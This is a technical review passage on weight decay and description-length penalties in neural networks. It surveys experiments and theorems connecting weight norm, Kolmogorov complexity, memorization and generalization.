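| Unique tokens | Compute (operations) | Perplexity at λ = 0.1 | Perplexity at λ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 million | 3 × 10¹⁸ | 23.38 | 22.93 |
| 250 million | 5 × 10¹⁸ | 22.91 | 21.66 |
| 250 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 23.13 | 20.34 |
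| 500 million | 1 × 10¹⁹ | 18.52 | 18.75 |
| 500 million | 3 × 10¹⁹ | 18.16 | 16.63 |

With 250 million tokens, doubling the compute from 5 × 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations still helped under strong weight decay but brought no improvement under weak decay.

The best weight decay can be far above the usual value. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens and tuned the decay strength λ, the learning rate and the number of passes over the data together. The best λ was 0.8 for a model with 150 million parameters, 1.6 for 300 million, and 3.2 for both 600 million and 1.4 billion, which is 32 times the default of 0.1. With λ fixed at 0.1, the largest model did worse than the one with 600 million parameters, but with tuned decay the loss fell steadily as models grew. The largest tuned model did as well as the standard method would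 with about twice as much data.

Two further results link the strong decay to scarce data. The best λ fell as Kim and colleagues added tokens, and it returned to 0.1 when they supplemented the 200 million tokens with billions generated by models they had already trained. But weight decay doesn't always help when data is scarce. It didn't help when they continued training an existing 3-billion-parameter model on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text.

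These results don't prove that small weights prevent the memorization. Lovelace and colleagues kept the learning rate fixed, so stronger decay also raised the effective learning rate. Kim and colleagues tuned the learning rate, but changing the peak of a fixed schedule can't reproduce every way that decay can change the effective learning rate over training.

Experiments on images suggest that the weight norm does not explain how well a network generalizes. D'Angelo and colleagues trained an image classifier repeatedly on the same data with the same λ but different initial learning rates. Several runs ended with the same training loss and weight norm, and therefore the same L2-regularized loss, but had different test errors. Only runs with large initial learning rates reached the lowest test errors.

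They conjecture that decay works here by keeping SGD noisy. Without decay, a classifier that fits every example can keep lowering its loss by enlarging its weights, and the gradient noise approaches zero along with the loss. Decay stops this growth, and the remaining noise steers training toward solutions whose outputs change little when the weights change slightly. If this is right, decay still pushes networks that see their data repeatedly toward simpler solutions, but simplicity here means this insensitivity to weight changes rather than low representation cost.

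### Effects that the loss does not show

Weight decay can also change a model in ways that appear only in later training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters at different decay strengths, then fine-tuned them (trained them further on specific tasks). Plasticity is a model's ability to learn from this further training.

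| Model | Tokens per parameter | Best λ for pretraining loss | Best λ after fine-tuning on reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 0.5 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Llama-2, 4 billion | 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 20 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| OLMo-2, 1 billion | 140 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

In the longest runs, with 140 tokens per parameter, the pretraining loss was 2.609 at λ = 0.1, 2.621 at 0.3 and 2.706 at 1.0, but the two models with stronger decay did noticeably better after fine-tuning. This could simply be because stronger decay leaves smaller weights, and a given fine-tuning learning rate has a larger effect on smaller weights. But the advantage remained when Han and colleagues varied the learning rate, batch size and decay used in fine-tuning.

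The models also showed signs of internal simplification. An attention layer determines how strongly each token draws on the others, using scores that depend on the product of a query matrix and a key matrix. As in a two-layer linear network, an L2 penalty on these two matrices should lower the rank of their product. In the OLMo-2 models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of λ = 1.0 roughly halved this rank, but at the default of 0.1 the product remained nearly full-rank. Another pair of attention matrices, which controls what information a token passes on, stayed close to full rank even at 1.0.

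Stronger decay also narrowed the gap between training and validation loss and made a text's sentiment and topic easier to read from the model's internal activity with a linear classifier. Han and colleagues suggest that a lower rank keeps a model from fitting noise in its pretraining data and leaves it more adaptable. They did not vary the rank separately or match effective learning rates, so the higher plasticity could still come from differences in how training progressed.

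### When is stronger decay simplicity pressure?

For a large model trained in one pass over plentiful data, raising the weight decay strength λ within the usual range mainly affects optimization. A suitable learning-rate schedule can reproduce its effect on the loss, and the low-rank structure predicted by the theory is barely visible at the default strength. Raising λ in this range is unlikely to remove memorized material or select a simpler rule.

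Raising λ pushes a large model toward simpler functions when it trains repeatedly on a small dataset, because the model then fits the training data less closely but predicts new text better. In ordinary pretraining, setting λ around 1 lowers the rank of some matrices and reduces overfitting, but there is no clear evidence that the model learns simpler rules. The largest models in these experiments had about 5 billion parameters, and Han and colleagues caution that the benefits for plasticity may not outweigh a higher pretraining loss in much larger models trained for longer.

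To test whether a higher weight decay coefficient λ does more than change the effective learning rate, a designer can train a second model without decay and match its effective learning rate to the first. The learning rate then can't explain any difference that remains on held-out text or after fine-tuning. A lower validation loss still wouldn't show whether the model had learned the intended rule or a shortcut.

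## How can description length be penalized directly?

Weight decay penalizes large weights, but in a network with normalization layers, the size of the weights may have little effect on the function the network computes. A more direct way to favor simpler networks is to add the network's description length, in bits, to the loss. This requires a code for the weights whose length a computer can calculate and training can reduce.

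### The training loss already counts bits

Suppose a sender and a receiver both have the training inputs, but only the sender has the labels. In a two-part code, the sender first transmits a network with weights w, then the information the receiver still needs to recover every label exactly. The total length is

bits(w) + Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w)

where p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. The sum follows from a theorem of Claude Shannon: once both sides agree on a probability for each possible label, an efficient code needs −log₂ p bits for a label with probability p. A label that the network predicts with probability 0.99 takes about 0.01 bits, and one it predicts with probability 0.01 takes 6.6.

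This sum is the usual cross-entropy loss in different units. The training loss L(w) averages over the N examples and uses natural logarithms, so multiplying the whole expression by (ln 2)/N gives

L(w) + (ln 2 / N) · bits(w)

Minimizing the description length is therefore the same as ordinary training with a penalty, and the size of the dataset determines the penalty's strength. Adding a bit to the network's description reduces the total only if it shortens the description of the labels by more than one bit.

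The size of the penalty depends on the code for the weights. Any probability distribution α over weight settings gives a code in which the setting w takes −log₂ α(w) bits. Bayesian statisticians call such a distribution a prior. The obvious code, which stores every weight as a 32-bit number, is too long to be useful. Blier and Ollivier (2018), in *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, point out that it uses 32 million bits for a network with a million weights, while a plain list of the 50,000 training labels in CIFAR-10 takes 166,000, so minimizing description length would favor the list over any network of that size.

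### Noisy weights and bits-back coding

Hinton and van Camp (1993), in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*, observed that weight decay is itself a crude description-length penalty. Round each weight to a grid with spacing t, and take the probabilities of the grid values from a Gaussian (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation σ_P. A weight w then has a code length of

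−log t + log(σ_P · √(2π)) + w²/(2σ_P²)

in nats, the unit for natural logarithms (one nat is 1.44 bits). Only the last term depends on w, and adding it up over all weights gives the L2 penalty. But this code sends every weight with the same fine precision, even if the predictions hardly depend on it, which Hinton and van Camp called "a terrible waste of bits".

Their alternative replaces each weight with a Gaussian distribution Q, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A large σ means that the weight can vary a lot without harming the predictions. The sender uses a string of random bits to draw a precise value w from Q, then transmits w with a code based on the prior P. This takes −log t − log P(w) nats, which is a lot if the grid spacing t is small. The sender then transmits the labels. The receiver now has the complete training set, so it can run the same learning algorithm and reconstruct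 Q. From Q and w, the receiver can work out the random bits that the sender used, which amount to −log t − log Q(w) nats. Those bits could have carried another message, so they don't count toward the network's description length. This is the bits-back argument, which Honkela and Valpola (2004), in *Variational Learning and Bits-Back Coding*, trace to work by Wallace in 1990.

The grid spacing cancels, and the average net length is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from P to Q:

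KL(Q‖P) = average over Q of [ log Q(w) − log P(w) ]

Adding the expected length of the labels gives the variational objective:

KL(Q‖P) + average over Q of [ −Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, w) ]

For one weight and a Gaussian prior with mean 0, the divergence is

KL(Q‖P) = μ²/(2σ_P²) + log(σ_P/σ) + σ²/(2σ_P²) − ½

The first term is the L2 penalty on the mean. The others measure how precisely the sender has to specify the weight, and weight decay drops them. The difference can be large, as these examples with σ_P = 1 show:

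| Mean of the weight | Noise it tolerates (σ) | Squared-mean term alone | Full length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.72 bits | 1.2 bits |
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.72 bits | 10.0 bits |
| 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 bits | 12.6 bits |
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits |

The weight of 0.01 has almost no L2 penalty but takes the most bits, because the network needs its exact value. Small weights can therefore hold a lot of information under this code, although *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) has a theorem connecting weight norm and program length. The objective also favors networks whose outputs change little when their weights change slightly. D'Angelo and colleagues conjecture that weight decay produces this kind of simplicity when a network sees its data repeatedly.

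The variational objective discourages memorization. Blier and Ollivier gave random labels to the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. Ordinary SGD could memorize these labels, but a network trained with the variational objective ended up with no information in its weights and gave every class the same probability. The theory predicts this result. For any code, the chance of shortening a list of random labels by more than 11 bits is below one in a thousand, so storing the labels in the weights does not shorten the total description. With the true labels, the same network compressed the data, and about half of the total length was in the weights.

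Hinton and van Camp's test shows that the objective can also remove a real pattern. They trained a network with 521 weights to predict the effectiveness of peptide molecules from 128 measurements, using only 105 examples. Their prior was a mixture of five Gaussians rather than a single one, and it adapted during training so that weights clustered around a few shared values took fewer bits. On 420 other molecules, the squared error relative to always guessing the average was 0.286 with their method, 0.317 with carefully tuned weight decay and 0.967 with no penalty. Accounting for precision helped slightly, but most of the improvement came from having a penalty at all.

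However, a network that ignored its inputs and always guessed the average had a shorter description than the network that scored 0.286, and training at full penalty strength quickly produced it. Hinton and van Camp avoided this only by raising the strength in steps from 0.05 to 1. With so few examples, describing the real pattern in their code took more bits than it saved in describing the data. They called the result a serious embarrassment, either for the MDL principle or for their way of describing the weights.

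### Removing units and weights

Later researchers used the variational objective mainly to make networks smaller. In *Bayesian Compression for Deep Learning*, Louizos, Ullrich and Welling (2017) gave each unit's outgoing weights a shared random scale, with a prior concentrated near zero. After training, they deleted units whose scale was mostly noise. They then used the noise that the remaining weights tolerated to determine how many bits each layer needed.

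In a small image network trained on MNIST, this reduced the sizes of four layers from 20, 50, 800 and 500 to 5, 10, 76 and 16. Together with a codebook of shared weight values, it made the network 771 times smaller, while the error rose from 0.9% to 1.0%. By a rough count, the compressed weights take about 18,000 bits, less than a tenth of the 199,000 needed to list the 60,000 training labels. A larger network for CIFAR-10 became 116 times smaller, and its error rose from 8.4% to 9.2%. The larger network had to start from ordinary trained weights, because starting from random ones lowered its accuracy by another one to two percentage points.

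These networks had much shorter descriptions than the originals but did slightly worse on new images. Much of what the penalty removed must have been redundancy in how the weights expressed the function, rather than memorized material that hurt generalization.

A simpler penalty counts the weights that are not zero. In *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L₀ Regularization*, Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017) multiply each weight by a gate that is either 0 or 1 and penalize the expected number of open gates:

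λ · Σ πⱼ

where πⱼ is the probability that gate j is open. Gradient descent can't adjust a gate that jumps between two values. They therefore draw a random number between 0 and 1, stretch the range to run from −0.1 to 1.1, and clip whatever falls outside 0 and 1. The gate can then be exactly zero, but its probability of being open changes smoothly as training adjusts it.

This L0 penalty is a special case of the variational objective, with a prior that puts part of its probability exactly at zero. Unlike weight decay, it doesn't shrink the weights it keeps, because every nonzero weight adds the same amount to the penalty, regardless of its size or how many digits it needs. In principle, a network could keep the penalty low by storing a long list of exceptions in the digits of a single weight.

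### Coding the labels without sending the network

Prequential coding avoids the choice of a weight code. The sender transmits the first few labels without a model. Both sides train the same network on them, using the same random seed, and the sender encodes the next block of labels with that network's predictions. Both sides then retrain on all the labels so far and continue. If wᵢ₋₁ stands for the weights after training on the first i − 1 examples, the total length is

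Σ −log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ, wᵢ₋₁)

The sender never transmits the weights, since the receiver can reproduce them. Each term is the loss on a label the network has not yet trained on, so the code is short only if the network generalizes well from early on, when it has trained on little data.

Blier and Ollivier compared the codes on two image datasets. The lengths for stored and compressed networks leave out the bits for the labels, so the true totals are higher. The variational results are ranges because Blier and Ollivier give two slightly different sets.

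| Code | MNIST, thousand bits | CIFAR-10, thousand bits | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of labels | 199 | 166 | 10% |
| Network stored as 32-bit numbers | over 8,600 | over 428,000 | 92.9% |
| Network from earlier compression methods | over 400 | over 14,000 | 93.3% |
| Variational code | 22–24 | 89 | 62–67% |
| Prequential code | 4.1 | 45.3 | 93.3% |

Although variational training directly minimizes its own code length, the prequential code was about half as long as the variational code on CIFAR-10 and less than a fifth as long on MNIST. The networks with the shortest variational codes were small and inaccurate. From the variational results alone, one might have concluded that accurate networks can't compress their data.

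For simple statistical models, these codes should all have nearly the same length, about (d/2) · log₂ N bits more than the unavoidable uncertainty in the labels, where d is the number of parameters. But *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that the classical theory assumes that different weights always give different predictions, which is false for neural networks. Blier and Ollivier could not explain why the variational code did so badly. Training may have failed to find the best distribution Q, independent Gaussian noise on each weight may be too crude, or the ideal Bayesian code may itself be longer than the prequential one. They tried several Gaussian priors with similar results, so they doubt that the prior was the main problem.

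However, the prequential code cannot be added to the loss as a penalty. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) notes that the code's length depends on the learning algorithm and contains no term for the complexity of a particular network. A designer can use the code to compare training procedures, such as two strengths of weight decay, but it provides no gradient for the weights within a single run.

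The loss on each new label during training can be used to estimate how many bits a trained network contains. If this loss falls and then levels off, the area between the curve and its final level is the extra code length from not having the trained network at the start. Marty and colleagues use this area as the description length of a rule when they predict whether a network will learn a shortcut.

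Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, study a similar quantity called the prequential regret, which is the prequential length minus the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the final network. They prove that the expected regret is at least the description length of the final weights, in a code based on how the learning algorithm's results vary with the labels. The proof assumes a condition that fails if the network underfits, or if it memorizes so strongly that its weights almost identify the training labels. Nobody can check this condition directly for a deep network.

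They then computed the regret for 540 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different depths, batch sizes, weight decay strengths and dropout rates. Its correlation with the generalization gap was 0.92 for both the loss and the error rate. An estimate of the information the weights hold about the training set had correlations of only 0.25 and 0.08, respectively. On CIFAR-100, a version with 100 classes, three networks had a negative regret, which can't be a description length. All three were small and underfit because of excessive weight decay.

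This is weaker evidence for a link between compression and generalization than the correlations suggest. The prequential length adds up losses on examples the network has not yet seen, so it should be higher for networks that generalize badly. Yang and colleagues also derive a formal bound on the test error, but it includes the bits needed to specify which examples were in the training set, and these alone are enough to allow an error of 100%.

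### A test on six formal languages

To find out whether a description-length penalty selects exact rules, Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks*, chose tasks with known correct answers. A network reads a string one symbol at a time and predicts the probabilities of the next symbol. The strings come from six artificial languages:

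- aⁿbⁿ: some number of a's, then the same number of b's
- aⁿbⁿcⁿ: the same with c's added
- Dyck-1: correctly matched parentheses
- Dyck-2: correctly matched parentheses and square brackets
- Arithmetic: nested additions such as ((1+1)+1)
- Toy English: sentences such as "dogs think that dogs sleep"

The first three require counting, while Dyck-2 requires a network to remember which kind of bracket it has to close next.

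For each language, they had a small recurrent network that reproduced the correct probabilities, which they had either built by hand or taken from an earlier search. A network's description length covered its units, connections, activation functions and weights. They wrote each weight as a fraction, so 0.1 (1/10) has a short code and 0.02234 (1,117/50,000) has a long one. An L2 penalty instead penalizes 0.1 more, because it is the larger weight.

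A genetic algorithm then searched for better networks by repeatedly making random changes and keeping the networks with the lower sum of loss and penalty. The starting population always included the perfect network. Abudy and colleagues compared the MDL penalty with L2, with L1 (the sum of the absolute weights) and with no penalty, although in the last case they limited networks to three times the description length of the perfect one. The table gives the percentage by which the final network's loss on test strings exceeded the theoretical optimum.

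| Language | MDL | L1 | L2 | No penalty, limited length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 11.4 | 13.0 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.1 | 7.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 | 16.1 | 21.3 | 12.5 |
| Arithmetic | −0.4 | 1.0 | 1.4 | 7.0 |
| Toy English | 2.0 | 12.6 | 21.0 | 39.4 |

(The negative value is possible because the test set contains only part of an infinite language.)

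Under L2, the search replaced the perfect Dyck-2 network with one that took 2,248 bits to encode instead of 579. The new network fitted the training strings 5.9% better than the true probabilities do, so it had learned chance patterns in the sample. Under the MDL penalty, this kind of overfitting worsens the score, because it adds far more bits to the network than it saves in the data.

The MDL search also moved away from the perfect Dyck-2 network, but toward one with a shorter description. The new network took 327 bits to describe, 252 fewer than the perfect one, and added only about 9 bits to the encoding of the training data. The total description length therefore fell, even though the new network was 2% worse than optimal on the test strings. In Toy English, the MDL search selected a network that gave zero probability to a symbol that can occur. A description-length penalty can thus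 replace an exact rule with a shorter, slightly wrong one if the training data contains few cases where the difference matters.

In a second experiment, the search could change only the weights and biases, not the architecture. On Dyck-2, the gaps were 0.0% for MDL, 2.8% for L1, 11.2% for L2 and 19.5% without a penalty. But on the three counting languages, every method stayed within 1.3% of the optimum. Much of MDL's advantage on those languages therefore came from preventing the network from adding units and connections, which L2 does not have to do in ordinary training.

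Abudy and colleagues also used gradient descent to train the perfect networks for the counting languages. On Dyck-1, the gap grew from 0.8% to 4.4% with L2 and to 1.0% without a penalty. They used only one penalty strength in these runs, so weaker L2 might have increased the gap less.

The gradient experiment did not include the MDL penalty because gradient descent cannot optimize it. Changing a weight from 0.1 to 0.1001 changes its encoded fraction from 1/10 to 1,001/10,000, so the code length jumps instead of changing gradually. The genetic algorithm does not need gradients, but each run used 252 processor cores for up to two days to search for networks with descriptions of a few hundred or a few thousand bits, which are tiny compared with language models that have billions of weights.

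The search also had a favorable starting point. All of the perfect networks were available to it from the beginning, and some came from earlier searches that already used an MDL penalty. The experiments therefore show that the MDL objective mostly keeps an exact solution once the search has one, but not that training would find one. Abudy and colleagues mention that an earlier project with the same kind of penalty failed to learn Dyck-2 because its search was not good enough.

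### A differentiable penalty for transformers

Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning*, tried to remove both obstacles, the arbitrary weight code and the missing gradient. The codes described so far give short descriptions only to weights with certain patterns. A mixture of Gaussians, for instance, encodes repeated values in few bits, but a network may have a short description because of some other pattern that this code doesn't capture.

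Shaw and colleagues call a two-part code universal if, for every computable function, some setting of the weights computes it with a code length within a constant of the function's Kolmogorov complexity. For any data, the shortest description in a universal code is at most a constant longer than the shortest in any other two-part code. No finite transformer can have a universal code, because it can't run every program. But they proved that some families of transformer codes approach universality as the number of layers and the context length grow.

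The proof constructs a transformer that works as an interpreter. Its fixed weights simulate a general-purpose computer, and learned tokens at the start of the input contain the program. All layers share the same weights, so a longer computation does not make the description longer. The total description length is the length of the program plus a constant number of bits for the interpreter. Putting the program into ordinary weight matrices works less well, because the number of weights then grows with the square of the program's length. The rank of the matrices also grows with the program, so low-rank compression cannot remove the excess.

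The guarantee applies in the limit of large models and datasets, so in a real model the constant could outweigh everything else. It also applies to the minimum of the objective, which training may not reach. To make training possible, Shaw and colleagues combined the variational objective with an adaptive mixture of Gaussians, much as Hinton and van Camp had done, and proved that this version has the same guarantee. Its gradients are easy to estimate by sampling the noisy weights.

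Shaw and colleagues tested it on parity, the task of deciding whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd or even number of ones. Transformers usually learn parity for the string lengths in their training data but fail on longer strings. The researchers also constructed a correct solution by hand to compare its description length with that of the trained solution.

| Starting weights | Training objective | Bits for the weights | Bits for the training labels | Accuracy on training strings | Accuracy on longer strings |
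|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Ordinary loss | not measured | 25 | 100% | 56.4% |
| Random | Variational | 2.8 million | 240 | 100% | 60.4% |
| Hand-built | Variational | 870 | 0 | 100% | 100% |

The general solution scores far better on the objective than the solution that training found from random weights, and its description is over 3,000 times shorter. Gradient descent with the same objective nevertheless produced a network that did little better than guessing on longer strings. Raising the penalty's coefficient would not obviously help, since the general solution already had the better score.

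Shaw and colleagues looked for the cause in a smaller network that only had to copy its input. The hand-built solution used a prior with several narrow peaks, so that each weight could be close to one of a few shared values and take few bits to encode. When they trained the network from random weights, the peaks merged into one. They suggest looking for optimizers that prevent this, or for a different family of codes with the same guarantee.

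## Is a small weight norm the same as a short description?

A small weight norm may not guarantee a short description, because a small number can have many digits. Such a guarantee would be convenient, since training a network to have a short description is difficult, while adding weight decay only requires setting one coefficient.

A small weight norm does not guarantee a short description, because one small weight can store a lot of information in its digits. For example, the 4,795 Waterbirds labels can be written as zeros and ones after a binary point, giving a single weight between 0 and 1 that adds less than 1 to the sum of squared weights. Shifting the digits a thousand places to the right makes the weight even smaller without losing any of them. A network that applies the same layers repeatedly can recover the labels by doubling the number on each pass and reading the digit that crosses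 the point. Abudy and colleagues raise this objection to norm penalties in general, and their own encoding avoids it by writing each weight as a fraction and counting the digits.

The problem gets worse when weights can have infinitely many digits. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* points out that networks with arbitrary real weights can compute things that no computer program can, so their norm cannot bound program length.

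### A theorem for weights of fixed precision

Tiberiu Musat, who wrote that paper, rules out the hidden digits by assumption. Every weight must be a multiple of a fixed step δ and no larger than a fixed maximum. The network is a looped transformer, which applies one transformer block over and over and gains one position of working memory on each pass. Looping matters because it lets the network run any program. For functions f that some program computes on every input, Musat proves that

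min ‖θ‖² / δ² ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f)

Here K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f, and the minimum is over networks of every size that compute f. The ratio of the two sides tends to 1 as K(f) grows. The left side is essentially the representation cost of f, measured in units of the smallest nonzero weight.

One half of the proof turns a network into a program. Suppose the network has n nonzero weights. Each has size at least δ, so n is at most ‖θ‖²/δ². Units whose incoming weights are all zero do nothing, and removing them leaves at most about n units. A program can rebuild the network from a list of its nonzero weights. The list needs about log₂ n bits for each weight's position and a constant number of bits for its value. The whole program therefore has about n · log₂ n bits, so a network with a small norm always has a short description.

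The other half turns a program into a network. Using one weight for each bit of the program would make the norm too large, so Musat stores the program in the positions of the nonzero weights. In a large matrix of mostly zeros, the position of each nonzero weight encodes almost log₂ K(f) bits. A small circuit with a row pointer and a column pointer reads one entry of the matrix per pass and copies the program into working memory. A fixed part of the network then runs the program.

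Fixed precision answers the objection about digits because it limits how many bits a weight's value can hold. A network can store more information only by having more nonzero weights, and each adds at least δ² to the penalty. Storing the Waterbirds labels in 16-bit weights, for example, takes at least 300 weights.

However, Musat's weights take evenly spaced values, and those in real networks usually do not. Floating-point values are densest around zero. In bfloat16, a nonzero weight can be as small as 10⁻³⁸, and its square adds practically nothing to an L2 penalty. The format limits how much information a weight can hold, but storing that information may barely increase the penalty.

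### How large is large enough?

For a function whose shortest program has one million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of size δ, because log₂ of a million is about 20. But the formula holds only in the limit of long programs. With the matrix size that Musat uses in the proof, storing the program takes about 375,000 nonzero weights, and the circuit that reads it takes up to 28,000 more. Even for a function of 2¹⁰⁰ bits, far more than all the data ever stored, the matrix needs 36% more weights than the formula gives. A better choice of matrix would narrow the gap at realistic sizes, but the theorem doesn't guarantee any particular accuracy there.

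Because the theorem's formula is right only in the limit, we can't use it to determine which of two similarly complex rules has the smaller norm. For example, one rule might take 1,000,000 bits and the other 1,001,370, with the extra 1,370 bits needed to list the Waterbirds exceptions. The theorem is much more informative when comparing a rule with a lookup table many times longer than when comparing a shortcut with an intended rule of nearly equal length.

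The penalty's coefficient must also be set correctly, because the squared norm is smaller than K(f) by a logarithmic factor. If the loss is the total number of bits for the labels, Musat's coefficient is about log₂(C)/δ², where C is the length of the shortest two-part description of the data. If C is one million bits, each weight of size δ adds about 20 bits to the penalty. A rough estimate of C is enough, since doubling it raises the 20 bits only to 21. With this coefficient, the network that minimizes the loss plus the penalty gives a total description only slightly longer, in relative terms, than the shortest possible. That network may still compute a different function from the one with the shortest description.

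All of this concerns the global minimum, which gradient descent can miss, as it did in the parity experiment of Shaw and colleagues. Musat's theorem does not cover training dynamics, and its transformer has no normalization layers.

### Circuits instead of programs

*Deep Learning as a Convex Paradigm of Computation* (Jacot, 2025) proves a related theorem that doesn't require loops or fixed precision. It compares residual networks, in which each layer adds its output to a running sum, with circuits made of AND, OR and NOT gates. Because a circuit can only approximate a real-valued function, Jacot measures complexity by how fast the smallest circuit that approximates the function to within error ε grows as ε shrinks.

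The penalty on the network is not the sum of squared weights. A simplified version multiplies the size of each weight by how strongly the output responds to it:

R = Σ |θᵢ| · ‖∂f/∂θᵢ‖

If R is small, most of the network's connections can be removed. Deleting connections at random and enlarging the remaining ones to compensate leaves about R²/ε² of them and changes the output by only about ε. The pruned network can then be converted into a small circuit. Conversely, Jacot builds a residual network with a low penalty out of small circuits, provided that the function is not too steep. The rigorous proof uses a more complicated version of R, and its bounds in the two directions do not quite match. Minimizing the penalty guarantees only a circuit whose size is at most the square of the smallest possible, so ignoring constants, it could produce a circuit of a million gates when a thousand would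 be enough.

R is enormous for a weight that stores labels in its digits, even if the weight is tiny. Doubling a number a thousand times multiplies any change in it by 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so the output is extremely sensitive to that weight. Shrinking a matrix in front of a normalization layer doesn't lower R either, because halving the matrix doubles the output's sensitivity to it. The L2 penalty, by contrast, is small for a tiny weight whatever its digits store, and it falls when the matrix shrinks. Jacot's theorem is therefore evidence for a penalty that developers do not use, and Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) note in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* that it is not yet clear whether practical training minimizes R.

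The theorems also use different measures of simplicity. A short program that runs for a million steps is simple by Musat's measure, but the equivalent circuit is large because it needs separate gates for every step.

### Do random weights compute simple functions?

Some explanations of why networks generalize rely on typical weights rather than the smallest ones. If most random weight settings compute simple functions, training could easily arrive at one. Musat shows that the link between norm and program length does not extend to typical weights. Suppose we draw the weights of larger and larger looped networks independently from a common distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, networks with a small norm become vanishingly rare. If it stays finite, the nonzero weights are so scattered that almost no network connects anything to its output, and nearly all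 of them never produce a symbol. Musat leaves open whether the networks with many nonzero weights still favor short programs.

Ordinary networks of fixed size are biased toward simple functions. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, drew random weights 100 million times for a ten-layer network that gives a yes-or-no answer to each of the 128 strings of seven bits. They measured a function's complexity, K, by how much a compression algorithm could shorten its list of 128 answers. There are about 3 × 10³⁸ possible functions, and the number with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, so a function picked at random is almost certainly complex. But the probability that random weights compute a given function fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, which cancels the growth in the number of functions. After training on 64 of the strings, the networks did well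 on the other 64 if the target function was simple.

Mingard and colleagues weakened the preference for simple functions in networks with tanh units, whose output flattens out for large inputs, by drawing larger weights. When the standard deviation of the weights was 8 instead of 1, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average function. But the trained networks generalized much worse on simple targets, because the remaining preference was too weak to offset the large number of complex functions.

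In ReLU networks, the size of the random weights made hardly any difference to how simple the functions were, so we can't conclude that small weights make functions simple. The bias toward simple functions was also present before training, so it does not come from weight decay. This bias can be too strong, since the function that the strongly biased networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target.

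### Simple in which language?

Musat's theorem holds for any general-purpose programming language, because changing the language adds at most a constant to K(f), and that constant becomes negligible in the limit. The choice of language still matters on a finite dataset.

Ebtekar and colleagues give an example with the whole numbers from 0 to 18. Suppose f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. Most people would guess that f(x) = x, so that f(0) = 0. But the remainder when x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 is divided by 19 also fits all three observations, and it gives f(0) = 9. This function belongs to the family x³ − 4x² + ax + b, which contains 361 functions, as many as the family of straight lines ax + b, so we cannot reject it for belonging to a more flexible family. Learning theory's guarantees against overfitting apply to both families. More generally, any preference among hypotheses can be described as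 a preference for simplicity, because some code gives the preferred ones the shortest descriptions.

For weight decay, the architecture plays the role of the description language. Ranking the same functions by weight norm gives a different order in a deep network than in a shallow one, so the claim that low-norm functions are more likely to be right is always relative to a particular way of representing functions as weights. Sterkenburg and colleagues count this choice as part of the inductive bias, so it also needs justification.

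Ebtekar and colleagues reply by treating simplicity as relative to the learner instead of absolute. They measure program length on a computer with access to everything the learner already has, including data, software and other programming languages. They call this the learner's information vantage point. The theorem applies to an ideal learner that considers all programs and gives shorter ones more weight. Apart from a constant, its total prediction loss exceeds any rival's by at most the information about the data that the rival's code contains and the vantage point lacks. A rival can therefore do much better only if someone has built part of the answer into it.

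This is a good reply to the objection that the choice of language is arbitrary, but no computer can run the ideal learner. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) presents an argument that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct a sequence by always choosing a next bit to which the predictor assigns a probability of at most one half. A computer can generate this sequence, yet the predictor never learns it. Every practical method therefore fails to learn some computable sequences that the ideal learner would learn.

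The guarantee also limits the total loss rather than the loss on any single prediction. Suppose "reach something red" is 20 bits shorter than "reach a door" in the maze example. When the first blue door appears, the learner could give the right answer a probability of about one in a million without violating the bound.

### Why should the simpler rule be true?

Even if we agreed on a description language, we would still need to explain why the simpler rule should be the accurate one. We cannot explain this with the guarantees of classical learning theory, because they hold for any small set of rules, simple or not. Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no theorem that shows, without assumptions about the learning problem, that the simpler of two rules that fit the data is more accurate.

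Musat does obtain a guarantee for individual networks, by applying the error bound for short rules to their descriptions. With δ = 1, a network with squared norm n that fits N examples perfectly has an error on new examples from the same source of at most about

(n · log₂ n + C′ · n + ln(1/ε)) / N

where C′ is a constant and ε is now the probability that the bound fails. For n = 50,000 the first term alone is about 780,000, so with fewer examples than that the bound is empty. It also helps only if some network with a small norm fits the data in the first place. For random labels, none does. Whether one exists for photographs or text is a question about the data.

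Sterkenburg and colleagues find it too strong to assume that the world is simple, and they note that the success of machine learning cannot both support this assumption and be explained by it. According to Ebtekar and colleagues, past success cannot justify the assumption either, because expecting new problems to resemble old ones already requires an inductive bias. They defend simplicity more modestly, arguing that simple rules may fail but no method available to us would do much better.

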